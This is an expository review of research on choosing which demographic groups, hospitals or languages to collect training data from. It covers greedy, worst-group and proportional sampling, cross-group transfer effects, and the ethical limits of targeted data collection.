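The proof uses the fact that a model's last layer divides the possible lists into those it labels "yes" and those it labels "no". Among people with the same correct answer, the share of a group on either side is within ε of the share of everyone on that side. A model's accuracy for the group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy. This holds for both models, so their accuracies for the group differ by at most 2ε plus any difference between their overall accuracies.

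The limit is often too loose to be useful. With ε at 0.05, it allows a change of 10 points, which is larger than nearly all the measured slopes. For skin lesions, the limit was always above 50 points. With only 1,000 test images, chance differences inflated the distance, so even random halves appeared more than 0.25 apart. The theorem also concerns the whole list of numbers at once, and an average over single numbers can miss differences that appear only in combination.

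The correlations are more useful in practice. In two large radiology models, each pre-trained on over a million images, the correlation between separation and sensitivity was 0.60 to 0.95. Balancing the training data by view or type of scanner raised the groups' average accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect, as predicted from the distances. But each dataset had at most 11 divisions, and the most separated ones were mostly based on properties of the image, so the results are weaker evidence that the measure can rank demographic groups.

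Alloula and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty for separating the groups. The penalty reduced the distance between the groups by 13% and the average slope from 1 point to 0, which suggests that separation is a cause of sensitivity. However, the slope was already small, and overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%.

For a developer deciding what to buy, the main limitation is that these experiments kept the total amount of data fixed. Replacing an example from group 2 with one from group 1 changes group 1's performance by

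∂M_1/∂n_1 − ∂M_1/∂n_2

The slope is the difference between two entries in the same column of the table of effects. If it is zero, examples from the two groups are equally useful to group 1, though both may be useless. A slope of zero therefore supports buying from whichever group is cheaper, but it can't show whether more data is worth buying.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied the effects of adding training data, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added to the training set 1,000 patients from another hospital or, as a control, 1,000 more from the same one.

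At one hospital, every addition of data raised accuracy for Black and White patients, but nearly every addition lowered it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". More data from the same hospital usually helped, though it was rarely the best choice.

Tan and colleagues checked three rules that a developer might use to choose a source for a given group:

- Pick the hospital that raises the group's share of the training data the most.
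- Pick the hospital that has the most patients from the group.
- Pick the hospital whose patients from the group are most like those at the target hospital. They measured this by how well a classifier could tell the two sets of patients apart.

None of the three rules reliably predicted how much the group's accuracy would change, except that all three were informative for Black patients when one of the three types of model was used.

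These null results are weak evidence about small groups. Black patients made up between 1.5% and 52% of patients, depending on the hospital, with a median of about 9%, so a typical test set of 400 patients contains about 37 Black patients. If the models trained before and after adding data disagree on 10% of these patients, the measured change in accuracy for this group has a standard error of about 5 points. Tan and colleagues used five splits of the data, which could reduce this to 2.3 points at best. At the hospital with the smallest share, a test set would contain about six Black patients, and one changed prediction would move their accuracy by 17 points.

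Noise can hide a real relationship. With about 12 sources for each hospital, a correlation has to reach 0.58 to be statistically significant. If noise accounts for half of the variation in the measured gains, a true correlation of 0.7 will appear as about 0.5, and a test at a single hospital will usually miss it. The null results are more convincing for White patients, because every hospital's test set of 400 includes at least 170 of them. For smaller groups, the three rules are unproven but may still be better than choosing at random.

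Tan and colleagues tested a second dataset, in which adding emergency patients seemed to lower accuracy for Black patients with urgent admissions by 4.2 points. There were only 17 such patients, so changing one prediction would shift their accuracy by more than that.

One measure, the mean discrepancy, did track the changes in accuracy for all the minority groups. It is the gap between the share of a group for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who have it. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 4%, at least 6% of its predictions for that group are wrong. Adding data that reduced this gap tended to raise accuracy. This supports the view that base rates are a cause of harm, although some correlation is inevitable because the gap limits how high accuracy can be. The measure has limited use for deciding which data to buy, because the developer needs some of the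 new data to calculate it and could then measure accuracy directly.

### Adding calibration

Calibration after training can also reduce a mismatch in base rates. The developer adjusts the model's predicted probabilities so that, for example, about 30% of the people with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. Tan and colleagues did this with 200 further patients from the same mix of hospitals as the training data. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst sources of added data. Each cell gives the change without calibration, then with it.

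| Source | Black patients | Other patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2, +3.4 | +6.1, +8.7 | +2.3, +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6, +1.5 | +1.2, +0.1 | +0.7, +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1, −5.9 | −3.4, −13.0 | −3.4, +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining data addition with calibration generally works best. This is clearly true for White patients, but with the worst sources, calibration made the losses larger for the other two groups. This is probably because a sample of 200 contains few patients from small groups, so calibration mostly fits the majority. The figures for the best sources are also too optimistic, since each is the highest of 12 noisy results.

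How a developer collects a group's data can also affect the results. Borza and colleagues raised the shares of different groups in another set of intensive-care data, first by choosing which hospitals to sample from. Raising a group's share above its share of the test data then lowered performance for every group, whether patients were divided by ethnicity or by sex. This did not happen when they picked individual patients from all the hospitals, probably because reaching an unusual share through whole hospitals means relying on a few unusual ones.

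### A full table for languages

Researchers have come closest to estimating a whole table of cross-group effects for languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, covered 38 languages, or 1,444 pairs. They trained models on equal amounts of two languages, a source and a target. They then counted how many tokens a model needed to do as well on the target language as a model trained on 42 billion tokens of that language alone:

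score = 2 − (tokens needed / 42 billion)

If the source language contributes nothing, the model needs 84 billion tokens and the score is 0. If a source token is as useful as a target token, it needs 42 billion and the score is 1. A negative score means the source language does harm.

Even with these resources, Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly. They estimated the rest from other training results, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Average scores were −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts, so a second language more often did harm than good. Help was also generally not mutual, except between closely related languages such as French and Spanish. The correlation between the two directions was −0.11, so knowing that one language helps another is almost no use in predicting the reverse.

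Some of the harm comes from the models' limited capacity. Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages without worse results takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, because training on one language also improves results for others.

Their formula predicts performance from an effective amount of data, much as in the satellite example. A token from the target language counts fully, and tokens from other languages count according to estimated weights. When all other languages shared one weight, the R² for mixtures they had not used in the fit was 0.66. It rose to 0.82 when the three languages that most often appeared alongside the target had their own weights. Like the single-weight version, Rolf and colleagues' formula for demographic groups treats all other groups alike, so it may miss effects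 that matter for choosing an allocation.

Cao and colleagues estimate the table for ten languages using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among a team. A source language's credit is the average amount by which adding it lowers the loss on the target language, over all the combinations of languages it could join. Calculating this exactly would require training 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 models, so they used an approximation that takes a single training run. The table hardly changed between models with 50 million and 243 million parameters. For six languages, the correlation between the tables from the two model sizes was 0.99, even without the diagonal, which holds each language's effect on itself.

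They then used the table to choose a mixture and trained a model on it. Its total loss over the ten languages was 24.11, compared with 24.44 for equal sampling. Seven other mixtures all did worse than equal sampling, including one they planned with the *ATLAS* formula, which had a loss of 25.35. The models had 243 million parameters, and the results come from the developers of the best-performing method, but they suggest that a poor estimate of the cross-group effects can be worse than ignoring them.

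The best mixture contained 26% English and 20% Chinese, but only 1.5% each of French, Spanish and Malay. As with the satellite developer's countries 2 and 3, results for these three languages had to depend mostly on data from other groups. Demographic groups who speak the same language probably differ less than languages do, so the effects of one group's data on another's results may be smaller and harder to measure.

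### What to measure before buying

The easiest check is to compare base rates. If 5% of a group have the outcome but 30% of those in the data on offer do, the developer should find out why before paying for the data. A summary from the seller may be enough to make the comparison.

If the developer already has a pre-trained model and some examples from each group, they can measure the distance between groups without any training. They should also measure it for random divisions into groups of the same sizes, to see how much of the distance is due to chance. If two groups are no further apart than random ones, examples from either are probably interchangeable, and the developer can collect whichever cost less.

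Leaving out one group at a time, as Rolf and colleagues did with the skin studies, gives a rough version of the whole table. With eight groups, this takes nine training runs, or 45 with five seeds each. At ten minutes a run and the earlier price of $2 an hour, the 45 runs would cost about $15. The results measure the effect of all of a group's data, so they usually overstate what the next batch would add. Leaving out only part of a group's data gives a closer estimate, but the changes are smaller and harder to detect.

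None of these checks can reveal a problem specific to a new source. Before placing a large order, the developer should buy a small trial batch, train the model with and without it using several random seeds, and test both versions on every group. The test sets for small groups need the most attention, since harm to a group with 37 test patients could easily go unnoticed. If the trial batch helps its own group but harms another, the developer can try including each person's group as an input to the model, or training separate models, before deciding whether to buy more.

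## How does the greedy rule compare with equal, proportional and worst-group sampling?

Cai and colleagues compared the greedy rule with three simpler rules using simulated polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Each group had its own model, so one group's data could not affect another group's results. This makes it easier to see the effect of the rule for choosing groups.

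### The polygenic simulation

Cai and colleagues generated 200,000 artificial genomes of European ancestry and 200,000 of African ancestry. They picked 1,000 variants as causes of a disease, gave each a random effect, and added a random non-genetic component to each person's risk. The 5% of each group with the highest total risk got the disease.

To train a score for one group, they compared people who had the disease (cases) with people who did not (controls). They kept the variants whose frequency differed significantly between the two, removed neighbouring variants that carried nearly the same information, and weighted the rest by the strength of their association with the disease. They then converted each person's total to a probability.

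Performance was the average value per person of a hypothetical treatment. The treatment subtracts 5 units of value for each person treated and adds 100 for anyone who would otherwise get the disease, so it is worth giving to people whose risk is above 5%. Because 5% of the group would get the disease, treating everyone would add an average of 5 units per person and subtract 5, for no net gain. A perfect risk score would identify that 5%, and treating only them would gain 95 units each, or 4.75 per member of the group.

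Each training example was a pair of one case and one control, and all pairs cost the same. The developer started with 500 pairs from each group and bought 100 more at a time, up to a total of 5,000. The table shows the start and end of each group's learning curve, averaged over 50 simulations.

| Group | 500 pairs | 5,000 pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| African descent | 1.69 | 2.31 | 0.62 |
| European descent | 0.158 | 0.447 | 0.289 |

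Worst-group sampling chose European-descent data at all 40 steps. Even 5,000 pairs would bring that group only to 0.447, far below the other group's starting value of 1.69, so the European-descent group was always the worst. The later additions barely helped because the group's curve was nearly flat by then.

Cai and colleagues plotted the outcomes but didn't list the values. The next table is a rough reconstruction that assumes each doubling of a group's data adds a fixed amount for that group (0.19 for African descent and 0.09 for European descent). The greedy rows show the best allocation for each set of weights, which the real runs approached. The last column weights the groups by their shares of the US population, taken as 17.5% for African descent and 82.5% for European descent.

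| Rule | Pairs (European, African) | European performance | African performance | Sum | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2,500, 2,500 | 0.36 | 2.12 | 2.48 | 0.67 |
| Proportional | 4,100, 900 | 0.42 | 1.85 | 2.27 | 0.67 |
| Worst-group | 4,500, 500 | 0.43 | 1.69 | 2.12 | 0.65 |
| Greedy, equal weights | 1,600, 3,400 | 0.30 | 2.21 | 2.51 | 0.64 |
| Greedy, African weight 1.5 | 1,200, 3,800 | 0.27 | 2.24 | 2.50 | 0.61 |
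| Greedy, population weights | 3,400, 1,600 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.68 |

The proportional row involves a guess because Cai and colleagues print this allocation as 3,300 European and 700 African pairs, which adds up to 4,000 instead of 5,000. They may have left out the 500 starting pairs from each group, in which case the totals would be 3,800 and 1,200. The table instead applies the printed ratio to the whole budget.

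The reconstruction matches the pattern on the graph. Proportional sampling performs much worse than equal sampling for the African-descent group and modestly better for the other group. The greedy rule with population weights performs better than proportional sampling, both for the African-descent group and on average.

The greedy rule's lead over the best simple rule looks small. With equal weights it reaches a sum of 2.51, compared with 2.48 for equal sampling, and with population weights it leads by about 0.01. Its lead in the satellite example was larger mainly because one country's images cost twice as much, whereas here every pair costs the same. The greedy rule's main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know in advance which simple rule will suit the curves and weights. Cai and colleagues varied the ratio of the two weights from 1:1,000 to 1,000:1, and the greedy rule stayed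 close to the best allocation over a wide range.

### Limits of the simulation

Cai and colleagues chose disease-causing variants that were much more common in the African-descent group so that the scores would work better there. They warn that this does not reflect broader trends. The choice may explain why European-descent data helped so little. The training method ignored variants whose rarer form made up 1% or less of the copies in a group. Disease-causing variants that rare among people of European descent could not enter that group's score directly, however many people the developer recruited.

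The simulation covers only chromosome 20, about 2% of the human genome. It also has just two groups, so it cannot show how well the rule works with many small groups.

The simulation's large test sets (5,000 cases and 95,000 controls per group) also help the greedy rule. Measuring the value of the treatment takes many people, because a few gain 95 each and everyone else gains nothing or loses 5. The standard error of a group's performance is about 0.06 with 100,000 test people, but it would be about 0.6 with 1,000, which is as large as the African-descent group's gain from 500 to 5,000 pairs. Testing successive models on the same people would cancel some of this error, but a developer with a small test set would still follow the greedy rule much less accurately than the simulation suggests.

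### Evidence from real genomes

Real polygenic scores usually work worse for people of African ancestry. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* cites a 2024 study in which scores for cardiovascular disease had an AUROC of 0.77 for White Europeans and 0.66 for people of African ancestry. This is weak evidence about the groups' learning curves, because most scores come from European data. In *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026), for example, the European-ancestry sample for one smoking trait was about 22 times as large as the African-ancestry one. If both groups had the same curve and performance grew as the square root of sample size, the next African-ancestry participant would improve performance for their group about 4.7 times as much as the next European-ancestry participant would for theirs.

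It is fairer to compare how well the scores would work with equal samples. *Genetic and Cellular Architecture of Breast Cancer Risk in Multi-Ancestry Studies* (Li, Zanti et al., 2025) used genetic data from about 370,000 women to project learning curves for breast cancer. It assumed a separate score for each ancestry, built by much the same method as in the simulation.

| Ancestry | Genetic variance explained, 100,000 cases and 100,000 controls | AUROC at that size | AUROC with unlimited data |
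|---|---|---|---|
| African | 26.2% | 0.611 | 0.71 |
| East Asian | 39.4% | 0.634 | 0.71 |
| European | 38.6% | 0.621 | 0.69 |

At equal sample sizes, the African-antry score is slightly behind the European one, whereas the order was reversed in the simulation. It also has more left to gain, about 10 points of AUROC compared with 7. Worst-group sampling would therefore choose African-ancestry data. The greedy rule might well do the same, although the gain from the next batch can't be inferred from the total still to gain. Li and colleagues suggest that risk in the African-ancestry sample may be spread over more variants, each with a smaller effect. But their estimates of the number of variants, 8,308 and 5,235, have standard errors of 2,751 and 1,191, and the difference between ancestries was not statistically significant.

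The simulation also uses separate models, whereas the best current methods combine data from different groups. *Leveraging global genetics resources to enhance polygenic prediction across ancestrally diverse populations* (Pain, 2025) tested scores for ten traits such as height and cholesterol. For people of African and East Asian ancestry, scores that combined data from their own ancestry with European data predicted better than scores from either source alone. The best approach trained a score on each source and took a weighted sum of the two. European data therefore helps other groups too, and the value of the next African-ancestry participant depends on how much European data the developer already has, so the theorem that guarantees the best allocation for separate models no longer applies.

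The gain from a group's own data can vary greatly between traits. *Polygenic Scores of Cardiometabolic Risk Factors in American Indian Adults* (2025) compared scores trained on 2,000 American Indian adults with a score from a European sample about 200 times as large. The scores from the smaller sample explained 7.6 to 8.1% of the variation in LDL cholesterol, compared with 5.8% for the European score. But the European score was the best single-source score for four of the six traits. *Driving Global Health equity and precision medicine through African genomic data* also reports that scores trained on African data predicted blood lipids in sub-Saharan Africans better than European-derived scores did. A developer who measured marginal gains on one trait could therefore pick the wrong group for another.

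None of these studies chose participants step by step, so they cannot show how much the greedy rule would gain on real genomes.

### How worst-group sampling works

A developer who cares only about the worst-off group would instead prefer worst-group sampling. In the simulation, it gave the European-descent group a performance of about 0.43, the highest of any rule. When each group has its own model, no other rule can do better for the worst-off group.

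Abernethy and colleagues studied worst-group sampling for a single model that serves every group. Their basic algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current model's loss for every group on a fixed comparison set.
2. Draw one new example from the group with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that example.
4. After the last round, average the parameters over all rounds and use the result as the final model.

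They proved a limit on the final model's loss for its worst-off group. It holds when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley with no separate dips where training could get stuck. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition. After T rounds,

expected worst-group loss ≤ lowest possible worst-group loss + W × L / √T + 2R

Here W is the farthest the parameters can move from their starting values, L is the maximum steepness of the loss, and R bounds the error in the measured group losses. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the second term.

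The proof relies on the algorithm always training on the group that currently has the highest loss. A standard result about this kind of training limits how far the algorithm's average loss over these rounds can exceed the loss of any fixed model on the same examples. One such model has the lowest possible worst-group loss. Its average loss on any mixture of groups cannot exceed its worst-group loss, so the algorithm's worst-group loss must be close to the lowest possible.

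The last term depends mainly on the group with the fewest examples in the comparison set. Further rounds of training do not reduce this term. The guarantee also covers a model that learns once from each new example, whereas most developers retrain on all their data.

Abernethy and colleagues tested the method on 101,766 hospital records, using it to predict which patients would return to hospital. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the loss and the error rate for the two oldest age groups. On two smaller datasets, the worst group's loss fell during training, but the other groups' losses typically rose. A developer who maximises a weighted sum might reject that trade-off.

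### A minimum sample and a margin for error

Like always picking the largest estimated gain, always picking the highest measured error can leave a group without new data after one misleading test. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, add two safeguards. In each round the developer buys two examples from one group, adding one to the training set and the other to that group's test set. The choice of group works as follows:

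- If any group has fewer than t^ξ training examples after t rounds, buy from the group with the fewest. The number ξ is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, the minimum after 10,000 rounds is 100 examples per group.
- Otherwise, buy from the group with the highest upper confidence bound on its error. In the practical version, this is the measured error plus c/√n, where n is the number of examples from the group and c sets the size of the margin.

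Suppose c is 0.1. A group with a measured error of 20% from 400 examples has a bound of 20.5%, while one with a measured error of 19% from 25 examples has a bound of 21%. The developer buys from the second group because its true error could easily be higher than the measured 19%.

Shekhar and colleagues tested the rules on an artificial problem where the best training set had about 23% of its examples from one of two groups. Over 100 trials, the version with safeguards converged to this share, while pure worst-group sampling often got stuck at a wrong one. They call the pure version "greedy", but it ranks groups by their current error, not by the expected gain. Mixing in random purchases also works, but the developer has to choose how many. If half of all purchases are random and split evenly between two groups, each group gets at least 25% of the data, so neither group's share can be as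 low as 23%.

They also proved that the worst-off group's excess error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is now the total number of examples, and that no adaptive rule can do better in general. The proof assumes that a larger share of the data always lowers a group's error, and that the best model for one group makes fewer errors on that group than on any other. Under these conditions, exactly one mixture gives all groups the same error, and that mixture is also the best for the worst-off group. Abernethy and colleagues object that the second condition often fails in practice. When one group is much easier to predict, even the best model for the harder group may make fewer errors on the easier one.

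The table shows the accuracy for the worst-off group, in percent, in the three tests with demographic groups. The tasks were to predict sex from photographs (five ethnic groups), high income from census records (four groups defined by race and sex), and credit risk (men and women). "Proportional" means the dataset's own mix of groups.

| Task | With safeguards | Pure worst-group | Equal | Proportional |
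|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from photographs | 94.6 | 94.6 | 91.9 | 93.3 |
| Income | 80.1 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Credit risk | 72.1 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 71.5 |

The safeguards had a clear benefit only on the photographs, where they reduced the standard deviation between trials from 1.2 points to 0.3 but did not raise the average. The credit dataset has only 1,000 people, and results varied by 3 to 4 points between trials, so its differences mean little.

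### When the budget goes to a group that cannot improve

In the census data, white men had the lowest accuracy even though they made up 63% of the sample. Their accuracy ended up near 80.5% under every rule, which is about the most logistic regression can achieve for them even with a separate model. Worst-group sampling kept collecting data mainly from white men, although accuracy for other groups could still have improved.

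The greedy rule and worst-group sampling choose the same group whenever the worst-performing group also has the largest marginal gain. This happens, for example, if the groups have separate models, identical learning curves with diminishing returns, and the same weights and prices. The group with the least data then has both the lowest performance and the most to gain from more data, so both rules lead to equal sampling.

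The rules give different allocations when a group has the highest error because of noise or bias. In the earlier case, where 11,000 examples are divided between groups A and B, worst-group sampling leaves both errors at 19.1. The greedy rule with equal weights takes about 8,740 examples from A and 2,260 from B, which leaves errors of 6.7 for A and 19.4 for B. Compared with the greedy rule, worst-group sampling lowers B's error by 0.3 points and raises A's by 12.4.

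To avoid this, Shekhar and colleagues add a term that measures whether a group's accuracy has been rising. It uses the Mann–Kendall statistic, which is the number of rises minus the number of falls across all pairs of earlier and later measurements. For accuracies of 70.0, 71.2, 70.9, 72.1 and 71.8, there are eight rises and two falls, so the statistic is 6. They divide the statistic by its standard deviation, multiply the result by a chosen constant and add it to the group's upper confidence bound. This makes the rule more likely to choose a group whose accuracy is rising steadily and less likely to choose one whose accuracy has levelled off.

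The test used artificial data in which one group's accuracy soon levelled off at a low value while the other's kept improving. The trend term raised the second group's accuracy by 4 points and left the worst-off group's about the same. The change brings worst-group sampling closer to the greedy rule, since both now respond to progress. But the Mann–Kendall statistic measures how consistently accuracy rises, not how much, so five tiny rises in a row count as much as five large ones.

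### Low accuracy and few examples as a stand-in for gain

Kumar and colleagues' sampling rule for predicting where people will go next, described earlier, also avoids estimating gains. It instead assumes that groups with low accuracy and few examples have the most to gain. In the main test, they sampled 10,000 of 170,000 phone users in one Texas county, in ten batches, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. A prediction counted as correct if the person visited at least one of 20 suggested places in the following week. The table shows accuracy in percent for the better of two models.

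| Group | Uniform sampling | Low accuracy and few examples (β = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| Hispanic | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| Asian | 45.0 | 47.4 |
| Black | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| Overall | 50.1 | 50.5 |

The gaps narrowed mainly because the groups with the lowest accuracy improved, with little loss of accuracy in the other groups. They narrowed much less for the second model, a transformer. Its sum of the gaps between all pairs of groups fell by 8%, compared with 37% for the better model.

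It is unclear how much the accuracy part of the rule contributed. With β at 100, a 10% difference in the product of accuracy and number of examples changes a group's weight by a factor of nearly 14,000. In effect, the rule picks the group with the smallest product until the products are about equal. With the final accuracies in the table, the products are equal when about 24% of the examples come from the White group, 25% from the Hispanic group, 26% from the Black group and 26% from the Asian group. This is almost equal sampling, which Kumar and colleagues did not test. Their only baseline was uniform sampling from all users, which is roughly proportional.

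The groups are also approximate, because Kumar and colleagues did not know anyone's race or ethnicity. They found smaller gaps between four inferred clusters of users, and the gaps between actual racial and ethnic groups may be different.

### A different measure of fairness

Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026), in *FairBED*, choose data for a different purpose. They want a dataset that teaches a model to predict an outcome but teaches it as little as possible about any link between the outcome and a sensitive attribute such as sex. They call this link coupling. It is zero if, once the model has a person's other details, learning the person's sex would not change the prediction. One version of their method gives each possible purchase the score

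expected information about the outcome − β × expected increase in coupling

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The developer can see each candidate's details before choosing, but learns the outcome and the sensitive attribute only after paying for them. The greedy rule works the other way round, because the developer chooses a group before seeing anyone in it.

Hedman and colleagues measured coupling by switching the recorded sex of each person in the test set and averaging the change in the predicted probability. The table shows the results for census data, with high income as the outcome and 400 purchased labels.

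| Method | Accuracy (%) | Change in prediction when sex is switched (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 82.9 | 5.9 |
| Most informative, no penalty | 83.8 | 7.3 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 80.1 | 4.2 |
| Penalty, β = 10 | 74.1 | 3.3 |

Part of the reduction could reflect less accurate models. To allow for this, Hedman and colleagues also compared their method with random samples that gave the same accuracy. The change in predictions was then up to 26% smaller on the census data and up to 33% smaller when predicting which students would graduate.

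Low coupling can conflict with equal or high accuracy for every group. In the earlier example of a blood test with a different threshold for each group, the penalty would discourage a developer from collecting the data that reveals the difference. *FairBED* therefore suits decisions in which group membership should make no difference, such as setting insurance premiums regardless of skin colour. The greedy rule's utility is a better fit for a medical test that has to work well for everyone.

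### Missing comparisons

Researchers have not tested these rules against one another under equal conditions. Cai and colleagues compared the greedy rule only with the pure version of worst-group sampling, which has neither a minimum sample nor a trend term. Neither Abernethy and colleagues nor Shekhar and colleagues included a rule that estimates marginal gains and maximises a weighted sum. Hedman and colleagues compared their method with random choice and standard ways of picking informative examples, but not with any rule designed to improve group performance.

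A more useful test would run all the rules on the same real demographic data, with a shared model and unequal prices. Every rule would have the same budget, which would also cover the test examples that the adaptive rules need. Researchers could then score each final model by a weighted sum, a sum of logarithms and the performance of the worst-off group, so that no rule is judged only on the measure it was designed for. Every such test should include equal sampling because it needs no retraining. It also came within about 1% of the greedy rule's utility in the reconstruction of the polygenic simulation when the groups had equal weights.

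## When is collecting more data from a group the wrong response?

Every adaptive rule for choosing groups relies on measured performance, but a group's score can rise without the model becoming more useful to that group. Collecting the data can also cause harm.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Developers often want to predict something they can't observe directly, such as how much medical care a person needs, so they label each example with a stand-in that is easy to look up, such as how much the person's care cost. Rolf and colleagues, citing work by Jacobs and Wallach on measurement, warn that if the stand-in is a poor one for some groups, more thorough data collection is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

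Suppose a hospital offers extra help to patients whose costs a model predicts will be at least $6,000 a year. In group 1, each chronic illness adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly costs. In group 2, it adds $1,500, because these patients have worse access to care and get less treatment for the same illness. The model's inputs are each patient's illnesses and postcode, and the postcode reveals the group. With little data from group 2, the model applies group 1's pattern to everyone. The table shows what happens to a patient from group 2 with three illnesses.

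| | Little data from group 2 | Plenty of data from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| Actual cost | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Error | $1,500 | $0 |
| Extra help | Yes | No |

The group's learning curve looks excellent, but the patient has lost the extra help that an equally ill patient from group 1 still gets. The model has learned from the additional data to reproduce the difference in access to care.

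Obermeyer and colleagues documented a real case in 2019, involving a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted costs, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Police records have a similar problem. Suppose 10% of people in each of two areas commit an offence in a year, and the police catch 40% of offenders in the first area and 20% in the second. The records would then show offence rates of 4% and 2%. Collecting more of these records would make both estimates more precise but would not correct them.

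Collecting more data from a group doesn't correct systematic mistakes in its labels. Random mistakes are less serious, because they partly cancel out as the number of examples grows. If annotators who are unfamiliar with a dialect mark friendly messages as abusive, a model trained on thousands more of their labels will learn to do the same. The greedy rule may favour collecting more data from the dialect's speakers, because a consistent mistake is easy to learn and measured performance rises quickly.

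To check for this, the developer can pay for better labels on a sample of people already in the dataset. In the hospital example, doctors could assess the needs of 200 patients from each group. If the model's predictions match the recorded costs but not the doctors' assessments, the developer should spend the money on a better target, such as the number of illnesses, before recruiting more patients.

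Rolf and colleagues raise a related concern: if the model's input features are informative for the majority but much less so for a smaller group, the best allocation may include a lot of data from the smaller group, even though better features or a different model would help more. They suggest investigating the reason when a group's best allocation is far above its population share. This is only a rough warning sign, because diminishing returns alone can justify giving a 10% minority a quarter of the data.

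### Subgroups inside a broad category

A group's average can also rise while some of its members gain almost nothing. Suppose 90% of a group speak one dialect and 10% speak another, and a developer buys 1,000 recordings at random from the whole group.

| | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dialect | 85 | 90 |
| Smaller dialect | 60 | 60.5 |
| Whole group | 82.5 | 87.1 |

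The group has gained 4.6 points, and the greedy rule would probably select it again. But the gap between its two dialects has widened from 25 to 29.5 points. Recruitment can widen the gap further, because a recruiter paid a fixed fee per person has a reason to find the members who are easiest to reach, and nearly all of them may speak the larger dialect.

The police face-recognition test described earlier had such a gap, with far more false candidates for Black women than for Black men. Subgroups can also affect one another. Rolf and colleagues split two of the skin-lesion studies into their seven parts, left out one part at a time, and saw signs of strong interactions between the parts.

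The developer can set a separate quota for each subgroup, but this requires knowing which subgroups matter. Looking through a sample of the model's errors is an easy way to start identifying them. Each subgroup also needs its own test examples, so a developer with a small budget can check only a few.

### Who bears the burden

Rolf and colleagues also warn that targeted collection can place an undue burden of surveillance on a group or bypass people's consent. The New York Daily News reported such a case in October 2019. Google wanted a diverse set of faces so that a feature that unlocks a phone by recognising its owner would work equally well for everyone, which is the usual reason for targeted collection. A contractor's workers offered people $5 gift cards for face scans and were told to look for people with darker skin. Some of the workers said managers had sent them to homeless people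 in Atlanta and encouraged them to describe the scan as a selfie game.

The greedy rule can make such practices look efficient because its formula includes the price the developer pays but leaves out the burden on the people who provide the data. Suppose two groups have equal weights and equal gains per example, but members of one ask $20 for a scan while members of the other accept $5 because they are poor. The gain per dollar is four times as high in the poorer group, so a developer following the rule buys from that group first. Paying everyone the same rate removes this incentive. The developer can also add an estimate of the burden on each person to the price, although nobody can put an exact dollar value on a loss of privacy.

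It is safer to first rule out data that people have not knowingly agreed to provide, then rank the remaining options. If consent were weighed against performance, a large enough gain in performance could outweigh its absence.

The people who supply the data may also gain little from it. More photographs of a group can reduce false matches in police searches, which protects its members from wrongful suspicion. But a more accurate program may lead the police to search for members of the group more often. They can judge better than the developer which effect matters more, so the developer should ask them before collecting the data.

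Cai and colleagues accept that their method may not apply when a developer can't responsibly expand a dataset. Their example is data about people's encounters with the police, where collecting more data can mean more stops. They add that privacy can outweigh both accuracy and fairness, and suggest using synthetic data or a different model in such cases.

### When the best allocation gives a group nothing

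A different objection applies even when the labels are sound and everyone has agreed to take part. Maximising utility can mean buying no data from a group that is small or expensive to reach. In the satellite example, the allocation with the best average leaves out country 2 and the expensive country 3.

A high price for a group's data often reflects earlier neglect. Recruiters may have no contacts in the community, and few people may have experience transcribing its dialect. A developer who treats the price as fixed prolongs that neglect.

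One defence of the calculation is that insisting on images from country 3 makes the other countries lose more than country 3 gains. This is a good argument if only the total matters, but it is weaker if a gain for one group can't make up for a loss to another, as many people believe about claims to fair treatment.

The calculation may also be too narrow because, as Cai and colleagues note, utility could include the value of data for training future models. The first good dataset from a neglected group could help many later projects, so it may be worth much more than its effect on the current model.

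A developer who wants to guarantee something to every group can raise a group's weight, or set a minimum number of examples or a minimum level of performance. The table applies each remedy to the satellite example with the same budget of 1,000 units. The developer divides the budget to get the best possible result under each remedy.

| Remedy | Images from countries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Performances | Average |
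|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5, 17.3, 17.3, 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Weight of 5 for country 3 | 368, 0, 132, 368 | 22.8, 16.1, 18.8, 22.8 | 20.1 |
| At least 100 images per country | 350, 100, 100, 350 | 22.7, 17.0, 18.4, 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Performance of at least 18 | 335, 210, 60, 335 | 22.7, 18.0, 18.0, 22.7 | 20.4 |

A higher weight is the least predictable remedy, because country 3 still gets no images with a weight of 4 but gets 132 with a weight of 5. The extra weight also doesn't help country 2, whose performance falls from 17.3 to 16.1 because the developer can afford fewer images overall.

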